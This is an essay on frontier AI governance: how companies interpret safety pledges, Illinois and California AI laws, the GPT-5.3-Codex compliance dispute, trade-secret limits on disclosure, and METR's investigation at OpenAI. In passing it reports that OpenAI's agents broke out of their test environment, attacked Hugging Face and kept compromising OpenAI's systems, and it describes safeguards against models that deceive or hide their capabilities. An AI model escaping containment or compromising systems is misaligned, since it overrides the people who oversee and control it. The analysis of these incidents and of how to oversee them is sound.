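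Google's explanation does not match its own conduct well. When Doshi gave it, Google had also not published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. If general availability triggered a report, that report was overdue. But Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro two months before the model left preview in June, earlier than its own interpretation required. Most likely, Google had fallen behind with its paperwork and chose a reading that excused the delay.

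OpenAI's record is also mixed. In February 2025 it published a full safety report on GPT-4.5, though it stated in the first version that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. Two months later, it published no report on GPT-4.1, giving as its reason that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, which may justify the difference, but the company had not announced beforehand that size would decide whether it published a report.

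Another test of an interpretation is whether it serves the purpose of the promise. A model report tells people about a model's risks and limits when they start to use it, and those risks are the same for people who start during an experimental phase. Google's exemption for experimental releases therefore defeats much of the purpose. OpenAI's exemption for models below the frontier does less damage, because a model that is weaker than its predecessors is less likely to bring new dangers. OpenAI's interpretation seems honest as well as convenient, while Google's seems mainly convenient.

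Companies can read the same commitment differently in good faith, because people can sincerely believe what suits them. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave volunteers identical papers from a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Those playing the injured plaintiff predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant. In a later version, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their sides before reading the papers, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

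Staff at an AI company always know which side they are on when they read a pledge, so they may conclude in good faith that it doesn't cover a release, particularly in the week before launch. Hiring more honest people wouldn't fully solve this. The experiments suggest that companies should decide what a commitment means before they know which reading will benefit them.

### The case for vague wording

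Drafters sometimes leave a text vague on purpose, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. This can be reasonable because it lets parties that can't agree on details sign what they do agree on and postpone the rest.

Vague wording makes a commitment easier for companies to sign. Zuckerberg described the September text as one "that the whole industry could come to", and six companies signed it within about a week of the idea coming up at a dinner, including companies with safety records as different as Anthropic's and xAI's. If the draft had required a published report and full access for an auditor with no ties to the company, some signatories would probably have refused, and the others would have had to decide whether to accept terms that a rival had rejected. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although the text demanded very little.

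Flexible wording leaves companies room to learn. A text that fixed one auditing method in September 2026 could have forced six companies to repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues criticise vague commitments but accept that flexibility lets companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one policy across countries with different laws. If Larch and Quarry both published their audits, other developers could compare the results and copy the better method.

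This second argument depends on what companies disclose. Nobody outside Larch can learn from its audit without seeing it, and the signatories have not promised to publish their audits. Vagueness is therefore easier to defend in a first text than in a permanent one. The signatories fixed five dates within ten weeks, which suggests that they can make a loose agreement tighter, but so far they have tightened only the timetable, not the substance of the commitments.

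Differing interpretations also mislead people who didn't sign the commitment. Six companies that sign the same text appear to agree on what it requires, and a customer or legislator who assumes they all accept the demanding reading will think the problem is closer to a solution than it is.

Companies could publish their interpretations in advance with little effort and still keep most of the benefits of vague wording. Before the January board meetings, each signatory could state which models its controls cover, what its internal team can stop, who its auditor is and what that auditor will not examine. Larch and Quarry could still make different choices, but customers could see how those choices differed, and neither company could switch to a more convenient interpretation after something went wrong.

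## Whether binding law removes differing interpretations

A law can be as vague as a pledge. The EU AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain any material change to their safety frameworks. A company must decide what counts as undue delay or a material change, much as the signatories of the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security decide when outside testing is appropriate. But under a law, an official can challenge the company's interpretation and a judge can overrule it.

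### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a requirement a rule if lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts, and a standard if a judge or official settles it afterwards. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is a rule. A duty to take "reasonable" care is a standard, because nobody knows for certain what it requires until a court judges what someone did.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed when a rule takes fewer resources than a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to find the right answer in advance, while a standard takes more work to use, because every company has to predict what a judge would decide, and in a dispute the judge still has to work out the answer. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit those that are rare or vary widely.

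Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. It could spend $3 million on research and prescribe a particular test (a rule), or spend $200,000 on a law that requires "reasonable" testing (a standard). For each release, working out what the law requires would cost $50,000 under the rule and $250,000 under the standard, mostly for lawyers and experts.

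| Releases before the law needs rewriting | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.25 million | $1.45 million |
| 14 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| 50 | $5.5 million | $12.7 million |

On these invented figures, the rule is cheaper if it lasts for more than 14 releases. Six developers each releasing four models a year would reach that number in seven months. The case for a rule then depends on whether the test is still good after seven months, which is uncertain in AI.

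Another advantage of a rule is that people can find out cheaply what it requires, which Kaplow argued makes them more likely to do it. But a rule misses cases that its drafters would have wanted to include. SB 53 doesn't apply to a developer whose largest model used slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous that model is.

Rules can be ambiguous too. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. If an engineer notices strange activity at nine on Monday morning and the safety team confirms an incident at nine on Thursday morning, the deadline could be Thursday morning or Sunday morning, depending on when the developer is considered to have learned of the incident. Still, these readings differ by only three days, while two readings of "reasonable" testing could differ by months of work.

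*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates when a requirement gets its detail from how much detail it has. By that definition, a vague pledge isn't really a standard. A standard gets its content late, when a court decides a case, but nobody has the job of deciding what a pledge means. Companies therefore face as much uncertainty as they would under a standard, but the public never gets a court ruling on what the pledge requires.

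### Who settles the meaning of a law

A regulator can settle some questions before companies act. The AI Act, for example, doesn't state how far a company must modify someone else's model before it becomes a provider with duties of its own. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. That turned a standard into something close to a rule, although the EU's courts have the final word on what the Act means. Nobody had the authority to do the same for the words "overall more powerful" in the 2023 White House commitments.

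Courts settle questions that guidance leaves open, as in American data security law. The Federal Trade Commission treats careless security as an unfair practice, but the statute it enforces doesn't mention passwords or firewalls. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, the commission sued. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, partly because the commission had published advice and earlier complaints that Wyndham could have read.

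That ruling binds the lower federal courts in the appeals court's area, so another company there can't easily win with the same argument. No similar ruling binds companies to one interpretation of a pledge. If OpenAI persuades a critic that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report under the 2023 commitments, Google can still argue the opposite about its own model.

Courts are slow, though. The appeals court ruled in Wyndham more than five years after the last break-in, and an AI company might release a dozen models in that time. Many cases end in a settlement, which binds only the company that signs it. A judge may also find an order too vague to enforce. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't identify any specific act that LabMD had to perform or stop. After losing the case,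 the FTC began writing more specific orders, which made the law clearer.

### The same audit in a pledge and a statute

The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315 both call for an external audit, so they can be compared fairly directly. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws, neither of which requires an audit. The Illinois audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins.

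| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no definition | An independent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| What the auditor examines | Whether the company's controls are working as intended | Whether the company complies with the law, and its internal controls for compliance |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | State officials, and the public in a summary and a redacted report |
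| When | Company hires an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Every year from 2028, with publication within 30 days |
| What follows a failure | The board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The statute has an answer in every row, but some of the answers settle less than they seem to.

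#### Who counts as independent

DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Illinois law as requiring "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. That clearly excludes a firm that owns shares in the developer it audits.

The law is less clear about Larch, the hypothetical developer that hired the adviser who had designed its controls. The adviser owns no shares in Larch but earns consulting fees from it, which could count as a financial interest. Every auditor earns a fee from the company it audits, though, so "financial interest" can't cover all payments, and an Illinois official or judge may have to decide which ones it covers.

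AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes a stricter test for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it in September 2026. The letter rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, that have other significant business with the company, or whose payment depends on what they find. Larch's adviser would be ruled out on the second ground.

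Anthropic has published its own test, although the accord didn't require it to. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The company has given a team from METR access much like an employee's, and METR will publish the results. This is close to the demanding reading of the accord.

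The two tests can still produce different results. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Anthropic's models. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it probably passes Anthropic's test, but the partnership looks like "other significant commercial business" under the letter's test. Both tests come from people who take independence seriously, and neither has legal force. In Illinois, at least, someone will eventually have the authority to choose between them.

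If a two-week audit and a four-month audit both satisfy the law, auditors have a reason to compete by doing less, because most companies will prefer the cheaper one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules under the White House accord that would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The writer has a business interest in such rules, but the problem is real and would also arise under a loosely worded statute.

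#### What the auditor has to ask

Summaries of the law differ slightly on the audit's scope. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act and the developer's internal controls for compliance. Carahsoft mentions only compliance with the developer's own safety framework. The difference matters for duties such as reporting incidents, which a company could neglect while still following its framework.

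On either description, the auditor asks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. Larch's monitoring system checks a random 1% of its AI agents' actions. If Larch committed to 1% in its framework, the system passes in Illinois, as it does under the accord, and the auditor has no clear duty to ask whether 1% is enough. In this row the statute adds very little. The White House's December statement that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" may even be broader than the statute.

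#### Publication, timing and penalties

The statute's main addition is wider disclosure of the audit result. According to Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, also lists rules on auditor access and record-keeping. Larch could report only that it had passed under the accord, whereas the Illinois statute would let a reader see at least some of what the auditor examined and notice that the auditor had never looked at a model.

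The accord's advantage is speed, since its signatories must have an auditor by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. According to Skadden, the Illinois duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, so a company that qualifies on 1 March 2028 has until 30 May to hire its auditor. The first published reports may not appear until well into 2028. But Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so it could produce a finished audit a year earlier than Illinois does, or it could fail to produce one.

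The last difference is the penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a customer or competitor can't sue under it. The maximum fine is as small as New York's, but an annual audit makes a breach easier to detect. If a company's chance of getting caught rises from one in ten to nine in ten, the expected fine for a first violation rises from $100,000 to $900,000. A company that could save $20 million by skipping a safety test would still be much better off financially, unless it also lost customers because of the published report.

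### A law that enforces the company's own words

SB 53 requires each developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself, so a dispute over compliance can become a dispute over what the developer meant. This happened about a month after the law took effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

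Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to that report, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone over long periods).

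| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A high cybersecurity rating | A high cybersecurity rating together with long-range autonomy |
| What this means for GPT-5.3-Codex | It needed the safeguards | It didn't, because it had not shown long-range autonomy |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own rating | Indirect tests and the judgment of OpenAI's experts |

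Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That seems right, because by the time it released the model, OpenAI already knew which reading would let it launch. A clarification released with the model is still better than one a spokesperson improvises after a complaint.

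OpenAI's reading also leaves a factual problem, because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests it considers a reasonable substitute. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, but it applied its strongest cybersecurity protections as a precaution. It was also unsure about the model's autonomy, but it treated the lack of proof as a reason to leave out the safeguards. OpenAI may have had good technical grounds for the difference, but it would have added the safeguards if it had applied the same caution to both questions.

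A judge would have arguments on both sides. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote this framework alone. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are reluctant to punish a company for breaking a requirement it could reasonably have understood differently. The ruling would matter to every developer with an unclear framework.

#### What came of the complaint

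California's attorney general does not appear to have sued OpenAI or announced a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally decline to confirm or deny investigations, but other companies still don't know which reading is correct.

SB 53 did make the accusation more serious for OpenAI, which had to defend its compliance with a statute that carries fines. Without the law, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word or asked the authorities to treat the framework as a misleading claim to customers.

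However, the law required very little. OpenAI could have rewritten the framework before the release and published its reasons, and the Midas Project would have had no case under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a developer need only choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

This kind of law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, as the FTC's power over broken promises does. Legislators, unlike the FTC, can correct this by requiring each framework to state what triggers each safeguard and how the company will test for that trigger. The Illinois audit may also help a little, because an outsider will have to decide each year what the framework means. An auditor who found the ambiguity in OpenAI's text before February could have asked the company to resolve it while no launch depended on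 the answer.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had strongly opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. It is also rewriting its own safety rules after its agents broke out of their test environment.

### Few decisions so far

Neither California nor the EU has much of a record yet of enforcing its rules on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case under it. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026 and doesn't appear to have used it.

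The few months of silence could mean that companies are complying, that officials are settling problems in private, or that officials lack the staff to find any. It is too soon to tell which. Whatever the reason, companies still have to interpret the main duties largely by themselves.

Both authorities can act quickly when the law is clearer. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Within weeks, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop, and the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok operates. Neither relied on its frontier AI law. California cited laws on sexual images, among others, and the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The images had identifiable victims and anyone could see them, whereas a missing safeguard on a programming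 model usually has no known victim and outsiders may never learn about it.

### Binding dates that moved

Deadlines set by statute can also slip. Most of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

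| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

Frontier developers gained little from the delay because the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. But the delay shows how a law can depend on later standards for its meaning. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such words into technical specifications that companies could follow, but they fell behind. Companies complained that they couldn't prepare for requirements that nobody had spelled out, and the EU gave them more time.

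Leaving the detail for later made the Act easier to write but caused problems when the detail came late. Companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 got no reward for being early, and may be slower to prepare next time. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature also postponed its law on discrimination by AI systems, from February to June 2026.

A legal deadline is still harder to move than a promised one. The EU's postponement required a published proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, and it applied to every company at once. The signatories of the White House accord promised only to "aim" to hold their board meetings by 31 January 2027, and any of them can miss that date without permission.

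## How trade secrets limit what companies disclose

Even when a promise or a law is clear, outsiders may be unable to check whether a company has complied because the evidence is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The recipe for Coca-Cola is the usual example. An AI company might claim the same protection for the mix of text it uses to train a model, or for a training method its rivals haven't found.

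### Why companies read transparency promises narrowly

An inventor who patents an invention has to publish it, and in return gets the exclusive right to it for about 20 years. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing, and the protection can last indefinitely. But the protection applies only against people who get the information improperly, for example by bribing an employee or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A competitor that works out the secret independently may use it. Once the owner publishes the secret, anyone may use it, and the owner can't get the protection back. An owner who shows the secret to an auditor doesn't lose the protection if the auditor has agreed to keep it confidential.

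A company that has promised to report on its safety tests can publish more details later, but it can't take back what it has already published. So its lawyers will usually prefer two pages of results to sixty pages that also explain how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, even if everyone there sincerely wants to be open.

The Seoul commitments leave room for this, because each company decides for itself when information is too commercially sensitive to publish.

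### What companies withhold

The best record of what companies disclose is a yearly scorecard, now in its third edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 are about what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about how people use it.

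The researchers invited 23 companies to take part, and seven sent in reports on their own practices. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company could then contest its scores, and these challenges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
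|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney, xAI | 14 each | Researchers |

The average score was 40.69. (Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in some places and 43 in others, and Meta's as 31 and 28, but only 46 and 31 fit their averages.) Companies disclosed much more about their rules for users than about how they built their models.

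| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| How the company obtained its data | 31% |
| Risks and risk testing | 32% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 38% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

Twelve of the thirteen companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer. Only four companies both tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM's risk tests were repeatable.

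The average fell from 58 in 2024, but that drop overstates how much less companies disclosed. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, and half as many companies wrote their own reports. A few direct comparisons are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the cloud provider that supplied its computing power.

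A low score can also reflect a lack of disclosure, as in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as high as those written by companies, partly because companies could add unpublished information. A low score also doesn't mean that a company broke a promise, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text required companies to publish their training data or computing power.

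### Commercial value, security and legal risk

Companies tend to give several reasons for secrecy at once, or one very general reason. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement, that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, writing that figures on computing power could help competitors copy its approach and attackers reverse-engineer its models.

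Google's point about competitors has some mathematics behind it. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

If a company discloses that it used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a rival can calculate that the model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Google is therefore right that harmless-looking figures can reveal more in combination. But the number of operations alone reveals much less, because a model half the size trained on twice as much text would require the same number.

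The public has good reason to want to know how much computing power a company used to train a model, because this helps determine which laws cover it. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in their final training runs, so outsiders usually have to estimate which models these laws cover.

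Companies also withhold information for security reasons, to protect against attackers instead of competitors. Google worries that if it described its data sources in detail, someone could plant harmful material where the company would collect it. If a company published the exact test it uses to check whether a model helps with biological weapons, it might give an attacker useful ideas. But security rarely justifies complete silence. Eight of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft, though both Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information. That is a better result than Wang and colleagues found for the White House signatories. Wan and colleagues credit their index with prompting some of the new disclosures.

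The third reason is legal exposure. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, and other developers face similar claims. A detailed list of training data would show copyright owners which companies to sue. A company that publishes a frank account of a model's risks may also help someone it later injures prove that it knew about them. Wan and colleagues think litigation discourages companies from describing their data, though neither Anthropic nor Google gave it as a reason.

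Trade-secret law protects information because competitors could profit from it. A copyright owner with a valid claim isn't a competitor, so fear of a copyright lawsuit doesn't make information a trade secret. But the same list of datasets can be valuable to competitors and embarrassing in court, and a company can truthfully cite its competitive value as a reason to withhold it without mentioning the legal risk.

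As a compromise, delayed publication would address much of the commercial and security objections to disclosure, because the data mix behind a two-year-old model is worth less to competitors than the mix behind next month's, and a company can publish a security fault once it has fixed it. But a company worried about lawsuits would usually want to wait until it was too late for anyone to sue.

### What the AI laws let companies keep secret

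California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The summaries of internal risks that it sends to the state are confidential, according to the California Legislature.

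A developer may have signed an agreement not to reveal another company's secrets, such as a data supplier's methods. Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53 allows redactions only for the developer's own trade secrets, so to redact a supplier's secrets, the developer would have to argue that another law required it to protect them. Such agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but probably not those it only permits. Martinez also finds it unclear what justification would be enough.

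The EU AI Act lets regulators see more than the public. Officials can demand technical documentation but must keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. The public gets a summary of training content, which must be "sufficiently detailed" but, according to the Act's preamble, should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

Under the European Commission's template for training data summaries, a large developer lists the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from, ranked by the amount of content taken. If it collected from 2 million domains, it would list 200,000, and the owners of the other 1.8 million couldn't tell for certain whether their sites were used. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not an illustrator's small one. Wan and colleagues expect these summaries to raise scores on training data,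 though they finished the 2025 index too early to measure the effect.

### xAI's challenge to California's data law

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers can give the number of data points as a range, and can estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The law has no penalty of its own, but the state can probably enforce it under its general unfair competition law.

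xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that the state is taking its property without paying. Even a partial account of its sources, xAI says, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only general descriptions, which help people compare systems, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

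On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he also found xAI's property claim too abstract, because the company first had to show that the information was a trade secret. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

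xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI wouldn't finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

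Companies have complied in very general terms. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary names broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups of data. Publishing summaries this general is unlikely to destroy a trade secret, which weakens xAI's case, though xAI could fairly answer that it doesn't know whether the state will accept such a short summary. Copyright owners learn almost nothing from these summaries, which also weakens California's claim that the law informs people.

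### The precedent from pesticides

xAI's property argument depends largely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their research on its safety. The agency could publish some of that research and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on its research, argued that the government was taking its property.

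The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose, because its value lies in keeping it from others. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
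|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto lost value |
| From 1 October 1978 | Clear notice that the EPA could publish safety data | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, so any data xAI has collected since then resembles the data in the last row, because xAI knew the rule and still chose to offer its product in California. For older data, xAI can argue that it invested believing it could keep its sources private. California can reply that, as in the first row, nobody had promised confidentiality. But unlike AI in 2023, the pesticide industry had already been regulated for decades by 1972.

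Later cases help xAI. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, holding that permission to sell a lawful product wasn't a fair exchange for a valuable secret. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court similarly described Monsanto's pesticide licence as a special benefit, unlike ordinary selling. But a cigarette maker's ingredient list is much closer to a recipe than a sentence such as "we used public websites", so California's position gets weaker the more detail it demands.

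Even if xAI proved a taking, it might not be able to stop the law. The Court refused to block the pesticide rules because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. A company that makes a voluntary pledge has no takings claim because it chooses to disclose the secret, but legislators who copy that pledge into law may face a constitutional challenge.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Confidentiality also affects what employees can tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

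OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't specify which information or policies were involved.

Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. The researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

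Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still reveal something outside that permission, and a company can apply a genuine rule more harshly to people who criticise it. Outsiders can't judge whether either happened here without knowing what the researchers shared, and that may be information OpenAI considers sensitive. The public also doesn't know whether any of it was a trade secret.

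Whistleblower law may not protect someone who shares a trade secret with METR. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. METR is a private organisation, so neither law clearly covers a conversation with it.

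The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, it also harms outside evaluation, because evaluators depend on staff to explain what is being evaluated. The company could reduce the risk by giving employees a written list of what they may tell an evaluator.

### Checking a claim without publishing the secret

#### Auditors bound to confidentiality

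An auditor can examine secret material and publish only the conclusion. For example, the auditor could confirm that a model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact figure. The external auditors promised in the White House accord could work this way.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows the strengths and limits of giving outside investigators access to confidential information. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators could publish the general scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, "for IP reasons", so they paraphrased others. In return, they could state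 at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text making that clear, and they wrote that it hadn't.

That statement solves the redaction problem well, because readers learn whether the missing material matters without seeing it. The access was also considerable, though less than METR has said an independent investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists those needs.

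| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board in the period |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
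| Searches of the training data | No search, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The limited scope of METR's review left the largest gap. OpenAI chose 13 July as the end of the period under review, although its agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that date. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plan for preventing another attack. An honest auditor's report can therefore be accurate and still omit what the public most wants to know.

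Outsiders also have to trust the auditor. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with companies, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators, had affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redactions. That candor is a reason to believe the rest of the report, but a company still has influence over what an auditor writes if it can refuse the next investigation.

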